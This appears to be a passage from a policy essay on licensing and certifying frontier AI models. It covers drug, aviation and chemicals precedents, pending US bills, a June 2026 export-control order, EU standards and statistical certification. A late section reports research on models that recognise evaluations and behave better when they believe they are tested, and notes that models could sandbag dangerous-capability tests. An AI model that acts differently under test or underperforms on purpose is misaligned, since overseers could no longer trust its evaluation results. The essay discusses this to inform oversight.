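Besides the burden of proof, AI regulators could adopt from drug approval the practice of exposing people in stages. A developer might first test a system on isolated machines, then release it to a small group of its own staff, then to a few thousand outside users, and finally to the public. The regulator would see the results of each stage before the next began and could order a hold, as the FDA can with drug trials. Developers already do part of this when they give trusted partners an early preview, but they decide for themselves when to move to the next stage.

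The stages could be short. If 5,000 people each made 40 requests a day, the developer would have six million requests to study after a month. A sample that large would reveal many common faults, but it would miss slow harms, such as growing dependence on the model, and the rare user who plans an attack and deliberately avoids the trial.

Tests of dangerous AI abilities have no equivalent of the clinical endpoint. Drug trials measure deaths and illness, or a substitute such as tumour size, which researchers can compare with how long patients live. AI tests also use substitutes, such as a model's score on questions about viruses in place of the chance that it will help to start an epidemic, but researchers have no record of such epidemics to compare the scores with.

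AI also has no equivalent of a drug's fixed molecule. A company that changed the active molecule of an approved drug would have to seek approval again for a new drug. An AI developer may change its model many times in the month after approval, mostly to fix faults, and requiring a new approval each time would discourage those fixes. An AI approval would therefore have to specify which changes the developer may make freely, which it must report, and which require a new decision.

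## Writing a licence for AI models

The best-known early attempt to set terms for licensing AI models is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. It treated licensing as the strictest of several ways to make developers follow safety standards, stricter than self-regulation or a supervisor with the power to fine. A developer would keep its licence only while it met the standards. The paper reserved licences for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate, and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 could place a burden on developers that was out of proportion to the danger.

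US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further the same year. Their framework, published by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, proposed an independent body to license sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. In 2025 they introduced a bill that relied on testing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would have required developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme before an advanced model entered interstate or foreign commerce. Congress passed neither proposal, but later drafters have faced most of the same choices.

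### Training, internal use or release

The evidence available to an authority depends on when it has to decide. Before training, officials can check only whether the data centre is secure, whether the developer has a plan for testing, and who can stop the run. Before internal use, they can test a finished model that has not yet reached thousands of employees or started work on its successor. By public release, they can know the most, but the model may already have caused harm, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face.

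Current bills would apply checks at different stages. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would have models tested before internal or external deployment. The SAFE AI Act would also cover development, letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or what inputs go into developing them, and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to in effect ban fully automated AI research.

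A limit on training inputs would be much easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. An inspector can check that a training run used no more than twice the compute of the previous one, but no agreed measure shows whether a model is twice as capable.

A sensible compromise would be a light permission before training, covering security and the test plan, and a full decision before wide internal use. The release decision could then focus on what release adds, mainly whether the safeguards hold up against outsiders trying to break them. But this arrangement would be tolerable only if each of the three decisions was quick.

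### The company or each model

Aviation authorities approve the design of an aircraft and separately certify the manufacturer's ability to build copies that match it. AI regulators could similarly license developers and approve individual models. A company licence suits arrangements that outlast any one model, such as security, incident reporting and the authority of safety staff to halt a project. Model approval suits dangerous abilities, because these can differ greatly between two models from the same developer.

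The 2023 Senate framework would mostly have licensed developers rather than their models. Developers would have had to register information about their models, but the licence conditions concerned their programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents.

A licence that covers only the company is hard to revoke. If hospitals and banks depend on a developer's software, revoking its licence would disrupt them all, so officials would hesitate to do it, and the developer would know that. Refusing to license one new model is less disruptive because customers can keep using the old one.

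If each model needs a licence, the statute must say which updates need fresh approval. It could let developers fix faults and strengthen safeguards freely, but require them to report new tools, such as one that lets the model run programs on the open internet. Developers would need a new decision from the regulator if a model's score on a dangerous-capability test rose sharply, or if its training compute rose by about 20 per cent over the last approved version, the margin McKernon and colleagues proposed for their register.

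### Conditions and grounds for refusal

A good licence condition is one that an inspector can check. If a licence requires a developer to "take appropriate steps to protect the weights", every theft can lead to a dispute about whether the steps were appropriate. There is little to dispute if the licence allows only 20 named employees to copy the weights and requires the developer to log each copy. The authority can change the limit of 20 later.

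A licence condition on incident reporting also needs a settled definition of a reportable incident, because it would be unenforceable without one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on an OpenAI blueprint that uses the phrase "critical safety incident". The paper notes that four years after a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

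A licence should also expire. American power reactors get an initial licence of 40 years, which would be far too long for an AI model. A year would be long enough, because tests improve so fast that a finding from last year may be worth little.

Lawmakers must also decide what findings justify refusing a licence. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from the model developing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the rival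 FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under existing law. A closed list of dangers restrains officials who might want to punish a company for other reasons, but it would also stop them from blocking a model that posed a serious danger not on the list. The law should at least allow the list to be amended by regulation.

### When the deadline passes

Developers want a fixed deadline, but agencies often miss deadlines. The statute must therefore specify whether a developer may go ahead if the authority has not decided in time. American chemicals law has at different times allowed and forbidden this.

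The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 introduced the 90-day notice that makers of new chemicals send to the Environmental Protection Agency. A company had to include the test data it already had, but it did not have to run tests. The agency could extend the review by up to another 90 days, and if it took no action by the end, the company could start production. Officials who wanted to restrict a chemical therefore had to build a case against it, often with almost no information about its toxicity. The rule also discouraged testing, since a toxicity test might give the agency a reason to object.

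In 2016 Congress reversed the default, so the agency must now make a finding about every new chemical before production begins. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start. If it finds that the chemical presents or may present such a risk, or that there is too little information to judge, it must impose restrictions, which can include a ban until the company supplies more data. If the agency misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still cannot start production until the agency decides.

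The queue grew quickly, and by early 2017 more than 600 notices were awaiting a decision, about twice the usual number. Since then, the agency has often missed the 90-day limit. Companies frequently agree to pause the review period, because the alternative may be a restrictive order. The change gave the agency more control over chemicals with little data, but it is much harder to tell whether this has prevented any illness, since the harm from many chemicals takes years to appear.

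OpenAI's blueprint resembles the law before 2016. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. The MONITOR Act resembles the law after 2016 because it prohibits the sale of unapproved models.

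Either way, the authority needs enough staff. Epoch AI's projections imply about 57 new notable models a year above California's compute threshold between 2027 and 2030. If each review took 30 days, nearly five would be in progress at any time, without counting updated versions. Drug regulation suggests that money can solve much of this problem. Since 1992 the FDA has charged applicants fees, used them to hire reviewers, and set target dates for its reviews. It meets most of these targets, and when it misses one, the drug still cannot be sold without approval.

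If the authority is late in deciding on an AI model, what happens next could depend on whether the developer can undo the release. The developer of a hosted model might be allowed to offer it to a limited number of users, say 10,000, until the authority decides. An open-weight model would have to wait for the decision, because nobody can withdraw it after release.

### Appeal and penalties

A developer who is refused a licence needs a quick way to appeal. An ordinary appeal through the American courts can take years, by which time the model would be worthless. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, so even after that wait, the court might rule only that the agency acted within its discretion.

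Aviation has a faster procedure. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the suspension takes effect at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there was an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. An AI statute could copy these steps almost unchanged, provided the appeal body had its own technical staff.

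Who has to go to court also matters. American antitrust agencies must generally persuade a judge to stop a merger, whereas under the Senate draft of September 2026 the government would block a model and the developer would have to challenge the decision. Putting the burden on the developer makes sense when a mistaken release could be catastrophic, but less sense when the order is to withdraw a model that has run without trouble for months.

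Fines alone would not stop a large developer from releasing a model without permission. The original FRONTIER Act capped fines at $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could accept a fine of that size as a small cost of launching early. To enforce a licence, regulators need court orders that can halt a release and fines that rise with revenue.

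### The bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues consider three bills serious: MONITOR, SAFE and a revised FRONTIER. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws, a change from earlier in the year. When the first version of FRONTIER appeared in July, a supporter quoted in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office praised it for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork".

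Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, independent organisations rather than officials would examine AI models. Schiff had called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The SAFE AI Act's bipartisan sponsors published an outline of the bill on 19 November with *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The bill would introduce civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other duties would not begin for 18 months, and several generations of models could appear before then.

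A separate group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, has been negotiating its own bill. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes what Reuters learned from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. These details come from unnamed participants in a negotiation and may well change.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar prefer a ban to a licence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the Act would criminalise AI already in use.

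| Bill | Main rule | Who would examine or oversee models | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Independent organisations, under a new Commerce regulator | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Binding federal safety standards; power to block | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft; most duties start after 18 months |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations and power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations, under a new Commerce regulator | Revised version of a July bill |
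| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care; power to block, with a challenge in federal court | Still in dispute | Reported in September 2026, without a published text |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors; pause on advanced development | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced September 2026 |

Two of these texts would also change who pays for harm. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another firm's computers while carrying out a harmless task, its developer would be liable even if nobody had told the model to do so. The Senate draft would instead create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A court applying a duty of care asks how carefully the developer behaved, whereas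 the SAFE clause, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, focuses on what the model did. The SAFE version is more useful to victims, because under a duty of care they would have to show fault in a design process they cannot see.

### Licensing without a statute

While Congress debated, the administration began to control releases itself. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 asking developers for up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written that week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan called the order an important step. Officials finalised the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it.

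The government made its first major intervention without using the order. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter cited national security and required the company to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but an American official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

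American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the letter's ban on foreigners covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable the models for all users, Fortune (2026) reported, though its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the government's action the first known use of export controls of its kind. By Anthropic's account, the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. In a statement quoted by LBC (2026), it added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

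Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that it appeared to have done so at the government's request. When the order came out, he had argued that it would create compulsory licensing in practice, and he thought the two episodes proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials giving permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it. Applicants for a reactor licence, by contrast, can read the requirements in published regulations.

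Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, as he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for a company with a stake in how models are regulated. But he and Ramakrishnan proposed his alternative, company-based coverage, a year before the order. Under it, a developer would know its duties in advance and would not need a separate permit for every release, which would remove much of the guesswork he complains about. The proposal doesn't cover what should happen when a well-run company produces a model with a specific, serious danger. A government still needs some power to stop a release in that case.

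Anthropic itself accepts in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute, according to DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Tech Policy Press criticised the planned federal reviews before they began, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight and that a process designed with the companies under review would not be independent. Published criteria and a binding decision would answer both Anthropic's and Tech Policy Press's concerns.

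The US government has continued to improvise. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, while Congress was still debating whether to require something similar.

### Would a licence protect the biggest companies?

Critics have long complained that licensing keeps out competitors. Friedman made this argument about licensing doctors and barbers, and OpenAI's early support for licences led many people to make it about AI.

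There is good evidence that regulation can have this effect even when it applies to everyone. After the European Union's data-protection law took effect in 2018, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and that the market for these suppliers became more concentrated. Google gained relative to its smaller rivals. The law is only a partial guide to the effects of a licence, because it was not one and it covered firms of every size.

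The usual reply is to exempt small firms. FRONTIER's sponsors argue, in material from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, that their bill does this by covering only firms that spend very large sums on research and development. Such an exemption protects a start-up in its early years, but the firm then faces a sudden cost just as it becomes big enough to challenge the leading firms. Phasing in duties gradually and publicly funding the first review would soften that increase.

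The companies' own proposals in 2026 don't look much like attempts to use licensing to keep competitors out. OpenAI's blueprint would deny the evaluator a veto, and Anthropic's draft would allow one only on narrow grounds. Firms that expected a strict licence to shield them from competition would presumably ask for one. The companies may still prefer a weak federal law out of self-interest, because it would head off tougher rules.

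### Delay, politics and flight abroad

A 30-day review is a serious delay for a model that may lead the field for only about 100 days. The effect could be smaller, because examiners can work while the developer is still running its own tests, and a delay that applies to every developer doesn't change which one is ahead. Either way, customers wait a month longer for a better product. The chemicals backlog is the best evidence that reviews can run far past a short statutory deadline, while the FDA's fees suggest that the wait depends heavily on staffing.

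Recent events show the danger of political discretion. The letter of 12 June removed one company's best models from sale, left its competitors' models alone and gave the public no reasons. Export-control decisions are also largely exempt from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. When OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.6, the chosen companies gained early use of a tool that their rivals could not buy. These events do not prove favouritism by officials, and the security concern may have been genuine, but outsiders could not check the reasons for the decisions.

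A statute can reduce the danger by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a fast appeal. All three leading bills are weak on this point because they would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter. The independent body in the 2023 framework would have been further from a president's control.

Strict rules might also drive developers to other countries. A licence attached to sales in the United States would be hard to escape, since a developer that moved to Singapore would still need permission to sell to American customers. A licence for training or internal use is easier to avoid, because a company could do that work in a foreign data centre. So far, companies' better-documented reaction to regulation is to withhold products rather than relocate. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer its new model for text and images in the European Union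 because of the uncertain rules there, which is a loss for European users.

### Free speech and open weights

In the United States, a licensing requirement must also comply with the First Amendment. In encryption cases in 1999 and 2000, federal appeals courts treated source code as a form of speech. Judges are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system because it did not guarantee a prompt court decision. The Court also required the censor to act within a short, fixed period and carry the burden of proof.

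It is unclear whether these demands apply to AI. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and courts allow more regulation of what software does than of the ideas it expresses. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to rule that a chatbot's output was speech. A licence based on measured abilities, such as success at breaking into computers, would be far easier to defend than one based on the opinions a model expresses. The *Freedman* safeguards are worth having even if the law does not require them, though shifting the burden of proof to the government would make a licence much weaker.

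The free-speech argument is strongest for open-weight models, because publishing a file for anyone to study looks most like publishing a book. These models are also the hardest to license in practice. The June shutdown took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled the computers that ran its models or could call the companies that did. Amazon's cloud business cut off "all users in all regions" at Anthropic's request, according to LBC. The same letter would have had almost no effect if Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier.

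A licence can govern the first publication of an open-weight model by a developer within the country's reach, and can require large hosting companies to run only approved models. It cannot recall published copies or stop a foreign developer from publishing its own model. For a model that helps people make pathogens, even a delay of several months could give vaccine makers and laboratories time to prepare. For milder risks, the benefit of a delay may not justify any restriction on publication.

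## Certifying a model against a safety standard

A licence based on measured abilities depends on certification, which requires a standard, a test, a pass mark and a period of validity. Britain's annual car inspection has all four. Its standard covers brakes, among other things. The tester runs the wheels on rollers, and a recent car passes the brake test if its braking force is at least 58 per cent of its weight. The certificate lasts a year.

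There are many tests for AI models but few agreed thresholds for passing them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Raman and colleagues note that a company could base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise but set thresholds that nobody can compare. Raman and colleagues recommend allowing a margin of safety for errors in the estimates and measuring any increase in risk against a suitable baseline. The choice of baseline can decide the result, because a model that helps a novice far more than a search engine does may help only slightly more than last year's model.

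### How an aircraft gets its certificate

In aviation, the sector with the best-known numerical pass mark, a manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which regulations apply to the design, and the agency adds special conditions for features that the regulations do not cover. They then agree how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test, ground test or flight test. When the agency has accepted all the evidence, it certifies the design. Each aircraft built to that design also gets its own certificate of airworthiness.

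For each type of failure that could destroy the aircraft, the guidance sets a maximum probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this number from accident records. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed about one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

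Flight tests alone could never confirm such a low rate. Airbus flew its A350-900 test aircraft for about 2,600 hours before regulators certified the design. Engineers argue from the components instead, using laboratory tests and the service records of similar parts, and they design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic. Suppose an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is:

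10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

This holds only if the failures are independent. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. More than 110 of the 296 people on board died.

An examiner can't build a safety case for an AI model from component failure rates and redundancy. Nobody has failure rates for the parts of a neural network, and running three copies of a model to check one another adds little redundancy because all three have the same faults. Even models from different companies may share weaknesses if they were trained on much of the same text. An examiner therefore has to rely mainly on testing the finished model.

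### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a product has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

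After 3,000 trials without a failure, an examiner can report with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. By the same rule, 2,600 flight hours without a failure would support an upper bound of about one failure in 870 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if there were one failure.

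The difference matters for a product as widely used as a chatbot. If people send it a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a thousand means a million failures a day, and a rate of one in a billion means one.

One aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 340,000 years to log three billion hours. Running three billion short AI tests is at least conceivable. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $3 million, which a leading developer could afford, though long tasks would cost far more and someone would have to mark the answers. More seriously, AI tests rarely satisfy the assumptions behind the formula.

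The trials may not be independent. If a tester writes 3,000 prompts by filling in 30 templates, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10 per cent.

Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random. If one prompt in ten billion gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, a test of three billion random prompts has about a three-in-four chance of missing it. But an attacker who finds that prompt by deliberate search can reuse it and post it online, and the model will then fail far more often than its certified rate. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure excludes sabotage, which airlines and airports handle through separate security rules, but misuse is one of the main risks that regulators want an AI certificate to cover.

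How people use a model can also change. Tests of a chatbot's written answers are poor evidence of how the same model will behave once a customer connects it to an email account and lets it run programs.

### A proposal for a numerical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, try to give AI regulators a numerical safety target similar to aviation's. They argue that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks demand safety without defining an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it. They consider ordinary benchmarks inadequate, citing research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after trivial changes to the prompt's wording or layout.

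Levy and Perl's proposal has two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of variations the system must cope with. For a car's emergency braking system, the variations might be glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They compare choosing the probability to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for getting around faster. An engineer can't calculate the right probability, so the authority has to choose it in public, before testing begins.

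The second stage is a statistical test that requires no access to the system's inner workings. A tester takes a photograph in which the system correctly recognised a pedestrian and makes many random variants of it. For each variant, the system gives every possible label a confidence score, and the tester records the highest score given to a wrong label. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tester can calculate how often a wrong label's score would exceed a set limit, even if this never happened in the sample. The tester repeats the process with many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

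The method can estimate rare failures from few trials because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but this assumption is also its weak point. Suppose the wrong-label scores average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A score of 0.50 is then eight standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve gives it a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. But a sample of a few thousand scores contains almost no information about the shape of the curve that far out, so the tiny probability comes from the assumption rather than the data.

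The method's estimates have been close to the true values where researchers could check them. Earlier work compared the method with exact counts on networks of 300 artificial neurons built for aircraft collision avoidance. Its estimates were within 1 per cent of the true values and took less than 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours. In a test of language models with random typing errors, the estimates were still close even though the scores often did not follow a bell curve. The models' estimated robustness was 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, compared with true figures of 94.61 and 93.84. These results are good evidence that the method works for failures that happen several times in a hundred, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

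Levy and Perl nevertheless use one in a billion per hour as the target in their main example, the braking system. The example illustrates the procedure and reports no measured failure rate for a real car. To allow for sampling error they use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes few assumptions and therefore needs a great deal of data. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the number of photographs required is:

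ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million photographs a second, the test would take more than 70,000 years. The paper acknowledges that the formula is very conservative and could reject systems that are safe enough.

Aviation doesn't measure software this way. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing could not establish failure rates anywhere near one in a billion for software. Regulators rely instead on a strict development process, DO-178, in which engineers trace every requirement through to the code and its tests. Levy and Perl credit this standard with an extraordinary record and say that no airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed under it. Their source dates from 2011, before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software largely followed its specification but the specification was dangerous.

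The certificate would also not cover deliberate attacks, unfamiliar situations or unfair treatment of different groups. Levy and Perl accept these limits, and add that if the bell curve doesn't fit one set of variations, a tester can look for a similar set that it does fit. For language models, that could mean replacing words with synonyms instead of adding typing errors. This makes the mathematics work, but an authority ought to choose variations because users produce them.

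The first stage of the proposal is more useful than the second, because an authority that has to publish an acceptable failure rate can't rely on vague words such as "appropriate" and "robust". The test could suit narrow products such as braking systems, with a target closer to one in a thousand. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, because the model's worst failures are of a different kind from mislabelled photographs.

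### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is a further problem for statistical certification. Drug and aircraft regulators don't face this problem; a pill, for example, works the same way inside a trial as outside it.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the nearest precedent for a model that behaves differently when tested. The company's engineers wrote software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. An AI model can recognize a test and change its behavior without any engineer planning it, because it can learn from its training text what tests look like.

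Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the human comparison group scored 92. Models were better at spotting tests in transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than in ordinary conversations, which is a problem because many of the most important safety tests involve agents.

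A model's behaviour can change when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. The rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a wide set of tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, models behaved better if they thought they were in a test than if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

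So 3,000 clean trials may show only how a model behaves when it suspects a test, and more trials of the same kind would not help. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or replay requests from real users, which is roughly what the West Virginia researchers did with cars. Replaying requests works well for finding common faults, but it can't show how a model would act in a rare and dangerous situation, such as a chance to copy itself to another computer, because real users' requests seldom involve one.

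Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem, since a model could deliberately do badly on them. An examiner can reduce this risk by retraining a copy of the model to score well and checking whether its results jump. This requires much deeper access than sending the model questions.

### The European Union's conformity assessment

The EU has the most developed legal scheme for certifying AI, though much of it involves no outside examiner. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, checking the system against the AI Act's requirements for risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and other matters. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

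For most of the Act's listed uses, providers assess their own systems. An independent "notified body" is involved mainly for certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Its certificates last up to four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, which is long given how quickly AI changes. A frontier model does not itself need a conformity assessment, but a company that builds a hiring tool on one must assess the tool.

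The Act's requirements are broad, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard benefit from a "presumption of conformity". An authority that doubts their compliance has to show where they fall short.

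The standards are late. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers postponed them, partly so that companies would have standards to work from. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They set deadlines of December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. The Commission had wanted to tie the deadlines to the availability of standards. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that lawmakers dropped that link, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

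National members of CEN and CENELEC normally comment on a draft standard in an "enquiry" and later vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, unusually, a positive enquiry would be enough for publication, with any comments held over for the next version. This saves months, but the first version may contain errors that reviewers have already pointed out.

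| Standard | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Adopted 12 July; applicable as a harmonised standard from 14 October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft sent out for enquiry in May |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Enquiry from 7 May; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry from 28 May; publication planned for May 2027 |

The dates for the first standard come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other dates come from the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and two iTeh Standards catalogue entries, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The quality management standard took legal effect about three months after it was adopted. If the logging standard appears on time at the end of May 2027 and takes as long to gain legal effect, companies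 will have about three months to apply it before the December deadline. After the first harmonised standard came out, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed 35 of the same committee's documents as still under development.

### Certifying the company's procedures

The first standard, EN 18286, covers how a provider governs, documents and controls a system throughout its life, and corresponds to Article 17 of the Act. A company that follows it should know who approved a change and where to find the test results. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate for a hiring tool or a medical system, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything".

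The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system rather than for the models themselves. An auditor checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, reviews its own performance and corrects mistakes. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks in between. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

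The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor does not have to test any model. Two developers could both hold the certificate even if one had a model that helped novices make pathogens and the other did not, so a buyer would be wrong to treat the certificate as a safety rating for a model.

Management standards can still improve safety. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel studied OHSAS 18001, an older workplace safety standard, at American firms. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but certification also seemed to reduce injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. Factories already knew a lot about what injures workers, so a system that made managers act on that knowledge could help. AI developers know less about what makes models dangerous, and a management standard can't supply the knowledge they lack.

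### Hazard levels

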